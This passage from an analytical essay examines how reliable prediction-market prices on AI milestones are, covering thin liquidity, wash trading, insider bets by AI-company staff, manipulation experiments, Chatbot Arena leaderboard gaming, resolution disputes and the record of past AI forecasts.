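In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) recorded TradeSports prices about every 30 minutes from March 2003 to October 2006. He sorted contracts on single-day sporting and financial events by spread, depth and volume. Prices in the more liquid markets were no better calibrated, and they were worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

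Tetlock attributes the mispricing to naive makers, the traders who post standing offers. When news breaks during a match, better-informed traders take those offers. The offers lost money on average, and while they lasted they held the price near its old level. Makers also tended to buy low-priced contracts and sell high-priced ones, which would help keep longshots overpriced.

But Tetlock left out any market with a spread above ten points or less than $100 in trades. He compared active markets with fairly active ones, so we can't use his results to judge an AI contract that nobody has traded.

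Polymarket prices seem to have been more accurate in busier markets recently. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) ranks the 1,000 highest-volume markets from January 2024 to March 2026 by volume, number of transactions and number of traders. Among the 679 that could be scored, the price a week before settlement was within 25 cents of the outcome in 152 of the 171 busiest markets (89%) and in 363 of the other 508 (71%).

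This test favours questions with obvious answers. A week before the 2024 election, Polymarket's traders priced a Donald Trump win at 66.7 cents. The test counts that as a miss because he won, although 67% may have been a good estimate. Only 19 of the busiest markets missed, but they held 22% of the volume in the sample, and contracts on that election made up 79% of those 19 markets' volume. Even the "quiet" markets were among the 1,000 largest of more than 600,000.

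Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political contracts from the 2024 election and counted how often the price pointed to the right outcome. It did so 93% of the time on PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, 78% on Kalshi, and 67% on Polymarket, the biggest exchange. *Building the truth machine*, an essay by Andy Hall of Stanford on his research with Elliot Paschal, cites these figures and reports that markets with more trading were no more accurate once Clinton and Huang controlled for the type of event.

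The ranking of the exchanges is less certain than that finding, because they listed different questions. Hall and Paschal found that only 70 of 131 settled US election contracts from 2024 to 2026 appeared on both Kalshi and Polymarket. The results change when the exchanges are compared on the same contests. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Kalshi and Polymarket both beat the models based on polls in every state compared, but not in the thin markets on House districts.

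Hassoun looked at how strongly prices react instead of how much people trade. Polymarket prices forecast best when they moved almost exactly as far as traders' estimates, with an average Brier score of 0.181. The score was 0.199 where prices overshot most and 0.186 where they reacted least. Thin markets tend to overshoot, so this is some evidence that they forecast less accurately, but the differences are small. Hassoun also assumes an automated market maker, which Polymarket does not use.

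The contracts that matter most to policy are often the least traded. Hall and Paschal found that the bid-ask spread on political contracts typically exceeds 20% of the midpoint. They call a contract "reportable" if moving its price by five cents would be expensive, and only 1.3% of the political contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket qualify. Hall lists AI legislation among the subjects where contracts are often missing or barely traded.

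Low volume alone doesn't make a price wrong. Hall notes that a market may have little trading because its price is already right, and that Wolfers and Zitzewitz found accurate forecasts in markets with 20 to 60 participants. Polymarket's June contract on the best AI model had 105 traders. For a contract like that, the spread and the date of the last trade are more useful than the volume. A reader could treat every value between the bid and the ask as equally plausible, and ignore the price if the spread is 20 cents.

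### Trades that people make with themselves

Volume is also easy to fake. In a wash trade, the same person or group is on both sides, so the trade adds to volume without anyone taking a risk. *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025) reports an estimate by four researchers, three of them at Columbia University, that wash trades made up 25% of all trading on Polymarket over three years. The share was around 60% in December 2024, about 5% in May 2025 and about 20% in early October 2025. Wash trades made up 45% of trading in sports markets and 17% in election markets. Beyoud gives no figure for AI markets.

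The estimate was possible because Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain. Fan and colleagues used the same method and describe how it works. Each account's starting score is the share of its trading in markets where it ended up holding nothing. The method repeatedly blends each account's score with the scores of the accounts it trades with. Accounts that pass contracts back and forth among themselves keep high scores, while an ordinary quick trader's score falls because most of her trading partners hold on to what they buy. Trades between two high-scoring accounts count as wash trades. The Columbia group flagged 14% of 1.26 million accounts this way.

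Estimates of wash trading depend on the method and the markets. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the contracts traded in their markets on geopolitical conflicts. Dubach counted only trades with the same account on both sides, which misses anyone using two accounts, and found 1% in the typical market and 22% in the worst. The Columbia researchers call their figures estimates. Kalshi does not use a blockchain, so outsiders can't run these analyses there.

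Polymarket's customers had a plausible motive to trade with themselves. The company had hinted that it might issue a token, and crypto companies often give new tokens to their most active users. Polymarket also charged no fees, so these trades cost almost nothing.

Wash trades add no information, but they can make an inactive market look active and a stale price look current. They also make rules of thumb based on volume less reliable, such as Yang's finding that λ is about zero in markets above $10,000. Even genuine trades are easy to count twice because the blockchain lists both sides of each one, so Mancino and colleagues kept only one side.

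### Bets from inside AI companies

In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", as Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff. WIRED first reported the firing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes its story. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

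WIRED also cited an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on each account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The events included the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before the browser came out, 13 wallets that had never traded before staked a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. That is more than three times the total traded on Polymarket's contract on the highest Arena score of 2026.

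These are suspicions, and the method can produce false alarms. New accounts often appear when a product is in the news, and a search that starts from winning bets will miss the new accounts that lost. Still, 13 first-time traders with an average stake of almost $24,000 are hard to explain by chance.

In a similar case, four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025, according to The Information. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. In June 2026, US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading after he won more than $1 million on Polymarket, as Hively (2026) reports in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*.

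Insiders help people who read the price but don't trade. Suppose YES on a release this month costs 30 cents and an employee knows that the launch is on Thursday. She keeps buying until the price is close to a dollar or her money runs out, which moves the price towards the truth before any announcement. A jump in a release-date contract with no public news to explain it is therefore worth taking seriously.

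Two Kalshi contracts on attendance at the 2026 Super Bowl show the difference insiders can make to a price. Bartlett and O'Hara describe one on Jeff Bezos. His stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet on NO. YES fell from about 70 cents to 30 in the week before the game, and Bezos did not attend. The other was on the actor Mark Wahlberg, who had been to earlier Super Bowls. YES stayed near 77 cents until the day of the game, and he did not attend either.

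A price that stays the same is much less informative than one that moves, because it may mean that nothing is planned or that the people who know are keeping quiet. Watching large accounts doesn't help much either. Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts earned most of the profit from betting on the dates of geopolitical events, but once the current price was known, their trades did not help predict whether an event would happen within days. Insiders add little to the prices of contracts on AGI by 2030, since nobody yet knows the answer.

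### Who trades against an insider

The person who sells to the employee is usually a maker, and makers can protect themselves by widening the spread or leaving.

If a contract trades at 50 cents and a fifth of the people buying YES know that the event will happen, a market maker who sells at that price loses 50 cents on each sale to an insider, or 10 cents per contract averaged over all her buyers. To break even, she has to charge 60 cents. If makers on the other side do the same, the spread is 20 cents. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi's makers typically charge about 3 cents over the midpoint, which covers their losses only if no more than 6% of buyers are insiders.

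The economist Hyun Song Shin modeled a bookmaker in this position in the early 1990s. The bookmaker adjusts the odds to guard against insiders, which makes longshots too expensive even though ordinary bettors judge the chances correctly. If there are enough insiders, the bookmaker closes the market.

Bartlett and O'Hara used Kalshi's trades up to March 2026 to test how this works. They compared contracts about a single company or person, such as those on earnings calls and chief executives' departures, with contracts on broad quantities such as inflation, share indices and the price of Bitcoin. Hardly anyone has inside information about where the S&P 500 will close. A contract on one AI company's next release is much closer to the single-company group.

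| | Single company or person | Broad quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | 15,516 | 462,651 |
| Trades | 3.0 million | 38.6 million |
| Average YES price minus share that settled YES | 4.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Contracts on which makers won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Makers' average profit per contract, before fees | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |

Purchases moved prices further in single-company markets, and almost none of the movement reversed, which suggests that the trades contained information. Bartlett and O'Hara also looked at periods of heavily one-sided trading at prices between 30 and 70 cents. In single-company markets, YES won 36% of the time when traders mostly bought YES and 22% when they mostly bought NO. In broad markets, YES won 50% of the time in both cases.

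Makers nevertheless stayed and earned more than twice as much per contract. Spreads in single-company markets were only about one cent wider when measured with the freshest quotes, and were no wider over the whole sample. The makers' profit came from the many customers who overpaid for YES. In the Bezos market, makers lost money to the fraternity but earned $29,274 overall because other customers kept buying YES.

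This protection can fail. In January 2026 Kalshi had a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. A Netflix executive said "Warner Brothers", the price jumped, and traders who had read the rules closely bought NO because the exact phrase was missing. Makers lost $85,407 during the call. These NO buyers needed no inside information, and AI contracts that depend on what counts as a "release" or as "AGI" give careful readers similar opportunities.

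Makers also have reason to leave when trading becomes one-sided. In single-company markets, they lost an average of $12 per $500 traded in the most one-sided fifth of periods, but earned $41 in the most balanced fifth. A maker who watches for one-sided trading will pull her offers just as an insider starts buying, so the next trades will move the price more.

The study probably understates how much insiders drive market makers away, because markets that makers have abandoned produce few trades. Bartlett and O'Hara also had usable quotes for only about 7% of the trades, mostly in larger markets. They note that Citadel Securities and other large trading firms stayed away from Kalshi during this period, partly because they could not hedge the contracts.

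For anyone interpreting AI prices, overpayment for YES may matter more than insider trading. Single-company contracts priced in the forties settled YES only 37% of the time. If AI release contracts behave the same way, a price of 45 cents could easily be eight points too high. This estimate is rough because the sample includes many contracts about which words an executive will say.

The exchanges are now policing insider trading more closely. Kalshi's rulebook bans anyone with access to non-public information about a contract's subject from trading that contract. Polymarket's rules of March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), ban trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and betting by people who can influence the outcome. Stricter enforcement makes trading fairer and should encourage market makers to stay. It also removes some of the trades that make release-date prices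 accurate, so future prices may be less accurate than past prices that reflected leaks.

### Paying people to trade

Besides markets on jobs, Empiricrafting proposes that AI companies and donors subsidise markets on technical milestones, such as scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Thin markets stay thin because nobody wants to be the first to trade at wide spreads, and the spreads stay wide until more people trade.

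A funder could break the circle by posting offers on both sides and accepting the losses, as the operator of an automated market maker does. Empiricrafting prefers sponsorship, which means paying other people to post offers close to the midpoint. Polymarket already allows this. Hall suggests that the exchanges put some of their income from sport towards such subsidies, and that charities and government research agencies contribute.

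Hanson's formula gives an idea of the cost. Suppose a funder opens a market at 50% on whether employment in some occupation will fall below a set figure in five years, and a specialist could establish that the true chance is 40%. For her to earn about $10,000 on average by correcting the price, B has to be about $500,000. The funder would lose the same $10,000 on average but could lose up to $347,000, and would have to set aside that maximum for five years. One such market for each of the roughly 830 occupations in the official US statistics would require $288 million in reserve and have expected losses of $8 million.

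A deeper market alone would still not attract the specialist. She would have to stake about $112,000 to earn her $10,000, a return of 9% over five years, or less than 2% a year. Doubling B doubles both her stake and her gain, so the return stays the same. A funder who wants five-year forecasts therefore has to pay interest on traders' stakes as well, or pay for the research directly.

Empiricrafting says it does not know how much sponsorship would be enough and would like to experiment. It also lists requirements for a workable contract that rule out many of the most interesting questions. The outcome must be checkable, the statistic must continue in the same form, no trader should be able to influence it, and people must care enough to trade. A contract on how many jobs AI has destroyed fails the first requirement, because nobody can observe what employment would have been without AI.

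Tetlock cites a model he developed with Robert Hahn in which subsidizing liquidity makes prices react too little to news, much as the forgotten offers did on TradeSports. AI companies have the money to fund subsidies and want the answers, but their staff are the most likely insiders. One reader of Empiricrafting's proposal warned that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a tight spread and heavy volume without adding any information.

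## Can someone move an AI market on purpose?

A company that subsidises trading on AI milestones may want good forecasts, or it may want a particular price. Someone who wants a particular price can trade until the market reaches it, or influence the outcome by moving a model up a leaderboard, timing an announcement or swaying the people who rule on the contract. Other traders can profit by correcting a false price, but they can't undo a changed outcome.

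### Why a false price can correct itself

In the earlier example of Hanson's automated market maker, with B at $100, moving the price from 20 to 40 cents cost about $29 for 98 YES contracts. If the true chance is 20%, the contracts are worth about $20 on average, so a manipulator who buys them expects to lose $9. The next trader can buy NO until the price is back at 20 cents, and expects to gain the same $9. If the manipulator pushed the price up every day for a month and other traders moved it back each time, she would expect to lose about $275 to them.

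*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) extends this idea with a model in which the manipulator cares about profit but also wants the price close to a target that other traders can only guess. Those traders expect her to push the price and allow for it, so her average target has no effect on the price. If her target becomes harder to guess, prices can become more accurate on average, because informed traders earn more and so have more reason to trade. The argument holds only if there are traders who suspect a manipulator, have a better estimate of their own and think the $9 is worth trading for.

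### Manipulators in the laboratory

Economists can test this in laboratory markets, where they know the right price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reviews the early experiments before reporting its own. In one early experiment (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006), an asset could pay three different amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the rest knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out the payoff. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew that this group had a reason to push the price up, and its attempts to do so had no effect.

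In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues ran an experimental market with observers who did not trade. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a hint that was right two times in three. Observers guessed the value from the prices, and manipulators received a bonus that depended on how many observers guessed a target value. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate than in markets without manipulators.

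In both experiments, manipulators paid for their own trading losses. Deck and colleagues removed that restraint by giving manipulators plenty of cash and paying them only when observers bet on the wrong answer. The manipulators also knew the true value. A manipulator took part in 16 of the 20 rounds, which destroyed the market's ability to pool information and misled the observers. The manipulation mainly distorted the completed trades, and offers not yet accepted remained informative.

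The experiment had only one session for each version of the market and was designed to favour the manipulators. Still, a company with billions of dollars and an interest in one small market looks more like these manipulators than like the earlier ones.

### From a racetrack to Manifold

The effect of a deliberate attempt to move the price in a real market can last from minutes to months. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, bet $500 or $1,000 on a horse, cancelled the bet before the race and compared the horse with another at similar odds. The odds moved visibly while the bet was in place. Some bettors seem to have followed the bet and others to have bet against it, with a net effect close to zero. Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, and the effect was gone within about 20 minutes, according to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction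 markets?*.

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studies larger attacks on election markets. On 15 October 2004, a single investor on TradeSports sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the total change in price was no longer statistically significant. The seller would have lost over 10% by buying the contracts back at once. An attack that September lowered the price by 13 points over 14 minutes, and the price took about another 45 minutes to recover.

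In the second setting, one of the two researchers made the attacks himself, placing 11 trades worth $3,116 in the Iowa markets on the 2000 presidential election, about 2% of all trading there. He chose which candidate to back using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index, so the trades contained no information about the election. Prices moved about 4% in his favour in the first half hour, but half of that move was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve. Iowa had two linked markets, one on who would win the most votes and one on the candidates' vote shares. When he traded in both at once, as someone with real news might, the effect lasted about a day.

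The third setting was the betting market that New York ran from 1880 to 1944, where party officials bet openly. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 newspaper accusations of manipulation, including fake bets between friends and offers that bettors withdrew when somebody accepted. In presidential races, odds on the Democrat rose by about 12 points around an alleged Democratic manipulation and fell back sharply two days later. When they added races for governor and mayor, prices were still above their earlier range five days after the alleged manipulation, which suggests that the effect lasted longer in local races. They could not rule out that real news had moved some of these prices.

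Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they randomly assigned 817 markets, many of them about AI, to three groups. They raised the price by five points in one group, lowered it by five in another and left the third alone. They spent at most Ṁ200 on each market, which was worth $2 in donations to charity at the time. The gap between the raised and lowered markets began at 10 points and narrowed to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

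The table shows how much of the push had disappeared after a week in different kinds of market.

| Markets | Share of the push gone after a week |
|---|---|
| All | 25% |
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% |
| Nobody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% |
| Question not on Metaculus | 23% |
| More traders than the typical market | 33% |
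| Fewer traders than the typical market | 17% |

The Metaculus comparison uses only 9% of the markets, and its result is borderline statistically significant. Busy markets also differ from quiet ones in other ways, so their faster recovery may not be due to the number of traders.

Rasooly and Rozzi later moved prices by four points in 110 of Manifold's sweepcash markets, where winners could get dollars, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again recovered only partly in the six days after each trade, so play money does not explain the partial recovery in the first experiment. Prices may have recovered faster this time, but the sample was too small to be sure.

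The pushes may have lasted because they were small. Traders can take a move from 30 to 35 for someone else's opinion, but a fall from 54 to 10 with no news looks wrong. Rasooly and Rozzi think a real manipulator could do better than they did by trading repeatedly and varying the amounts.

### The $30 million bettor of 2024

In October 2024, several large Polymarket accounts bet about $30 million on Donald Trump to win the presidential election. Polymarket said the bettor behind them was French. *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) traces the money on the blockchain. New money going into Trump YES contracts rose from about $0.1 million a day at the end of September to almost $5 million on 3 October. Other traders then put new money into Kamala Harris contracts. In early October, the correlation between the two flows rose from about 0.17 to 0.76, the highest level of disagreement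 in the campaign.

The market had become much harder to move by the time of the bets. Tsang and Yang's measure of how far a purchase of a given size shifts the price fell from 0.518 early in the year to between 0.01 and 0.04. They conclude that the market absorbed the money through heavier trading rather than extreme price changes.

Nobody knows what the price would have been without the bets, so it is hard to say how many points they added or for how long. The bets may not have been manipulation. Trump won, and a bettor who simply expected him to win would have made the same trades.

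### What a small AI market lacks

Size alone does not explain why Iowa's prices recovered within a day while Manifold's had not recovered after two months. The Iowa market had about 1,000 active traders and $167,000 in volume. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2025 had about as many traders and twice the volume.

A trader in Iowa who saw a candidate's price jump could look at the polls. The other markets Rhode and Strumpf studied also covered familiar questions with few possible outcomes, on which many people held a view. There are no comparable polls for AGI. Traders with nothing else to go on treat the price itself as evidence, which makes a push last in Rasooly and Rozzi's model. If traders fully trust the price, it never returns to its earlier level. Even when eleven simulated traders ignored the price and kept their own views, a push from 50 to 55 cents reversed by only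 40%, because cautious traders will not bet enough to cancel it. Prices are hardest to move when traders agree with one another, and traders disagree about AI timelines.

The wait for payment also protects a manipulator. In the earlier example of a milestone with a 10% chance and a four-year wait, buying NO without earning interest was worthwhile only once the YES price reached 26 cents. So someone could push the price from 10 cents to 25 and leave it there. A trader might still bet on a quick fall, but only if she expected others to do the same. With the interest Kalshi pays, the manipulator could push the price only to about 15 cents.

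Short-term contracts on heavily traded questions, such as which company will lead the leaderboard this month, have few of these problems. In other markets, a reader who sees an unexplained jump can compare the price with the Metaculus forecast and check whether the unfilled offers have moved along with the last trade.

### Moving the leaderboard

The law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) judge in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* that trading to distort a price is usually self-defeating. Going by Rasooly and Rozzi's evidence, that is too optimistic for small markets. Macey and Enriques worry more about "corruption-prone" contracts, whose outcome a trader can influence. They compare these to a life insurance policy on a stranger, which the law refuses to recognise because the holder gains from the death and loses nothing by it.

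People can influence the outcomes of most AI contracts to some extent. Employees can influence a release date, and anyone can vote on the Chatbot Arena, which settles most bets on the best model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found, using an offline copy of the Arena, that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the site had no defences. The real site already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users. Its developers worked with the researchers to add further protections, including logins, which they expect to make an attack much more expensive.

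*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the Arena let a few favoured companies improve their scores without fake votes, by testing several versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the study covers.

Picking the best of several scores inflates it even if the versions are equally good. If the scores of ten identical models vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest will be about 31 points above their true level on average. Real versions also differ in quality, and in the study's simulation, testing ten of them raised the best score by about 100 points. The team then submitted models to the live Arena and found that even identical or nearly identical ones gained from repeated entries.

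None of this breaks the terms of a leaderboard contract, which pays on whatever the ranking shows. Traders who know about the practice should include it in the price. It matters more to people reading the prices, because a 70-cent price on Google reflects its chance of finishing first under the Arena's rules, and its chance of having the best model could be lower. Contracts on whether any model will reach a given score are the most vulnerable, since one company's private tests can push a score past the threshold.

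Betting gives people little reason to rig the ranking because the markets are so small. The "best AI model" market for 20 June had $8,000 in trading volume, so even successfully rigging the ranking would have earned little. Sales and investment are a much stronger motive, and companies would want first place even if nobody bet on it.

According to Macey and Enriques, US authorities charged a Google employee over about $1.2 million in Polymarket winnings, which he made by betting on Google's "Year in Search" lists before the company released them. He is accused of knowing the rankings in advance, not of changing them. Macey and Enriques would let people trade on information they obtained lawfully, and would have exchanges and the CFTC reject contracts prone to corruption before they open. Checking every contract would be a lot of work, since exchanges listed more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone.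 Applied strictly, the rule could also remove most contracts on AI releases and AGI announcements.

### Who decides what happened

A manipulator could also try to influence the ruling on how a contract resolves. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) explains how the two exchanges make these rulings. At Kalshi, an operations team checks the source named in the contract, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. Customers have to trust one company, but they know who is responsible for the ruling.

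Polymarket relies on an outside system called UMA to settle its markets. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. The proposal stands if nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days. People object to about 1.5% of proposals, and those disputes go to a vote among holders of the UMA token, who submit their votes in secret and reveal them later. The vote takes two to four days, and voters who get it wrong lose some of their tokens.

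UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from controlling it. But no outside authority decides which voters were wrong, so the system penalizes those in the minority. This rewards honesty when the facts are clear, but when a contract's wording is vague, voters do best by guessing how others will vote, and a large token holder who also owns the contract has a reason to influence those guesses.

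Kota's own experiment gives an idea of how much room for interpretation there is. He gave three AI models the same search results on 1,189 settled Kalshi questions and asked how each had turned out. The best way of combining their answers matched Kalshi's ruling 83% of the time. The figure was above 92% for sport and finance but below 67% for companies and cryptocurrencies. Some of that gap is due to the models, which were far from the strongest available, and only 50 of the questions were about companies.

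AGI contracts are more open to interpretation than most. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter. Suppose an OpenAI executive tells an interviewer that the company's latest system can do that, without calling it AGI. Kalshi's contract on any company achieving AGI requires an explicit announcement, so the remark probably wouldn't count. Its older contract on OpenAI alone gives the committee less guidance. Polymarket's expired contract for 2025 also accepted an announcement by any "official representative", which could cover many people.

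The price has to allow for ambiguous announcements. If there is a 10% chance of a clear announcement and a 20% chance of an ambiguous one, which a committee would accept half the time, a $1 contract is worth 20 cents. Half of that value depends on the committee accepting an ambiguous announcement. Vague contract wording also gives power to the people who make announcements, since one sentence from an executive, even a joke, could start a dispute over more money than the executive's salary.

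### Who would want AI to look nearer, or further away?

AI companies raising money and the firms that sell them chips would gain if AGI looked close. Campaigners who want governments to act quickly might also welcome a high price on AGI arriving soon, while companies fighting new regulation might prefer a low one. An investor who has bet against AI shares would gain from a high price on a setback, such as the bubble bursting or a lab halting training.

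That last motive was already suspected in 1916, when New York newspapers carried stories that a financial agent with no political ties was moving the presidential odds to influence asset prices. Someone who had bet against AI infrastructure shares in October 2026 would likewise have welcomed 24/7 Wall St.'s article on the chance that Anthropic would pause training.

Press coverage can make a failed attack worthwhile. The October 2004 attack on Bush's price used about $20,000 and lasted minutes, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Rhode and Strumpf point out that a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000. AI markets are cheaper to move than the Bush market was, and reporters quote them just as readily.

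However, the people with the strongest motives have easier ways to influence opinion. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of the top AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Such a statement reaches far more people than a Kalshi price and probably also moves the price, whether or not the speaker believes it. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that well-placed comments on a market's page might shift its price, but they did not test this.

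None of these studies set out to test whether anyone has deliberately distorted prices on AI timelines, and the question remains open. Rasooly and Rozzi moved some AI prices themselves, but they left out questions that would settle after 2025, which excludes most bets on AGI. Trading records would seldom prove intent anyway, because a manipulator who buys AGI contracts to impress investors leaves the same records as an enthusiast who thinks they are underpriced. Rhode and Strumpf had the price and size of every trade in the 2004 attacks but still could not determine who was behind the attacks or why.

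## How have market forecasts about AI turned out?

Trading records include how a contract settled, but seldom why anyone bought it. By late 2026, enough AI questions had settled to compare some prices and forecasts with the outcomes. The evidence is patchy, and most of it comes from forecasters who staked no money.

### Scores for AI questions as a group

No study seems to have measured the accuracy of prices on AI contracts alone. Le's comparison of subjects leaves out technology launches. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) covers 5,703 settled contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket but does not score AI separately. Its author looked at the AI contracts and found them "too low-quality to be useful to anyone making a decision". A contract on this week's best model ends too soon to help anyone choose a supplier, and the Arena ranks models by users' votes instead of testing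 them on fixed tasks.

An anonymous analysis, *Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses*, has a technology category, though it includes more than AI. For contracts priced between 10 and 90 cents the day before they settled, it counts how often the side priced above 50 cents won. That happened for 82% of technology contracts with a simple yes-or-no question, the highest rate of seven subjects, and for 72% where several contracts covered one question, such as which AI model is best. The 82% is based on only 62 contracts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Most readers also need a forecast earlier than the day before a contract settles.

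In an analysis from before 2025, Metaculus scored its users' combined forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. A version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Critics had used a smaller sample to argue that the forecasts were little better than chance. Metaculus replied with a simulation showing that even if the community had known the exact odds of every event, luck would have given it a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. By the same reasoning, 64 questions are too few to show that the forecasts were well calibrated.

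Metaculus users did better on 88 questions with a numerical answer. Their error was 0.096 on a measure that averages the Brier score over every threshold, compared with 0.172 for a forecaster who treats all values in the range as equally likely. Forecasts on the AI questions still scored worse than those on the average question on the site, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy noted.

### The most heavily traded contracts

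The table contains AI contracts on Polymarket that ended in 2025 or 2026 with at least $1 million in volume, taken from three archive sites. It uses this fixed rule because picking out famous hits and misses would give a distorted picture.

| Contract | Volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a new frontier model on 11 December 2025 | $9.2 million | YES |
| Meituan has the best model at the end of January 2026 | $7.5 million | NO |
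| OpenAI releases a browser by 31 October 2025 | $5.5 million | YES |
| Google has the best model at the end of February 2026 | $4.1 million | NO |
| OpenAI has the best model at the end of April 2026 | $4.0 million | NO |
| OpenAI has the best model on 31 December 2025 | $2.8 million | NO |
| OpenAI has the best model at the end of February 2026 | $2.7 million | NO |
| OpenAI has the best model at the end of June 2026 | $1.8 million | NO |
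| OpenAI has the best model at the end of March 2026 | $1.7 million | NO |
| An AI wins the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | $1 million | YES last traded at 0.1 cents |

The list is incomplete. Seven of the ten rows come from Polyguana's *OpenAI browser in 2025*, which links to other contracts on the same company, so OpenAI appears far too often. The outcomes are also correlated. If OpenAI trails in February, it will probably trail in March too, so its five failures to lead the leaderboard are closer to one or two independent results.

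Trading volume was a poor guide to which questions were in doubt. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* lists 25 contracts with $29.0 million in volume, a quarter of it on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that lost. Exchanges count each share traded as a full dollar, so $7.5 million of volume at a tenth of a cent would have cost the YES buyers only $7,500. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February* shows another $22.5 million. The two events total $51.5 million, so Asterisk's count of $25 million for all contracts of this type must have left many out.

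Average scores over such events look excellent regardless of what the traders know. If one of the 25 contracts for January paid out, a forecaster with no knowledge of AI could have earned a Brier score of 0.038 by giving each company a 4% chance.

A better test would use the price one or three months before the outcome, but the archives seldom show it. Polyguana does for a smaller contract, with $899,200 in volume, on whether OpenAI would release a browser in 2025. YES cost 48.5 cents on 22 September, 29 days before the launch, and 71 cents a day before the contract settled. Thirteen new accounts bet on the launch in the last 40 hours, which may explain some of the late rise. The release of GPT-5.5 was easier to predict. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (Miller, 2026) reports that a contract on a release by 30 June stood at around 95 cents before the model came out on 23 April 2026.

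### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils, with six problems worth a total of 42 points. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that models from the two companies each scored 35 in July 2025, the minimum for a gold medal. People had been forecasting such a result for more than three years.

| Forecaster | Date | Chance of AI gold by 2025 |
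|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | By February 2022 | 8% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | By February 2022 | At least 16% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Manifold | By 24 May 2025 | 82% |
| Manifold | By 12 July 2025 | 45% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The first four forecasts were much too low. Christiano later explained, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he at first thought gold in 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate after looking at past problems. He expected that if an AI did win gold, it would probably be a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low threshold. Google and OpenAI instead used general language models in a year when the threshold was high.

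Manifold's price is more puzzling because it fell by almost half in the weeks before the contest. Its market had Ṁ5 million in trading, which is large for a play-money platform. A separate Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, stood at 44% by 1 July. Traders could test only the models that companies had released, and those did badly on Olympiad problems. When the price was still 82%, one Manifold user argued that OpenAI's o3 was hopeless at them. The models that won gold, an experimental OpenAI system and an advanced version of Google's Gemini, were not yet available to the public.

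The traders were right about released models, as Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025) settled NO. A market on AI capabilities may therefore lag behind the companies by as long as they keep their best systems private, unless company employees trade.

Polymarket's contract went wrong in another way. According to Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, the contract had that same title and drew 929 traders. But it paid only if the website of either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad prize showed that an AI had won. Yudkowsky had complained years earlier that the Grand Challenge called for the winning AI to be open-source before the contest began, which would have ruled out both companies' models. AI reached the gold standard twice in 2025, but the last buyers of YES paid a tenth of a cent.

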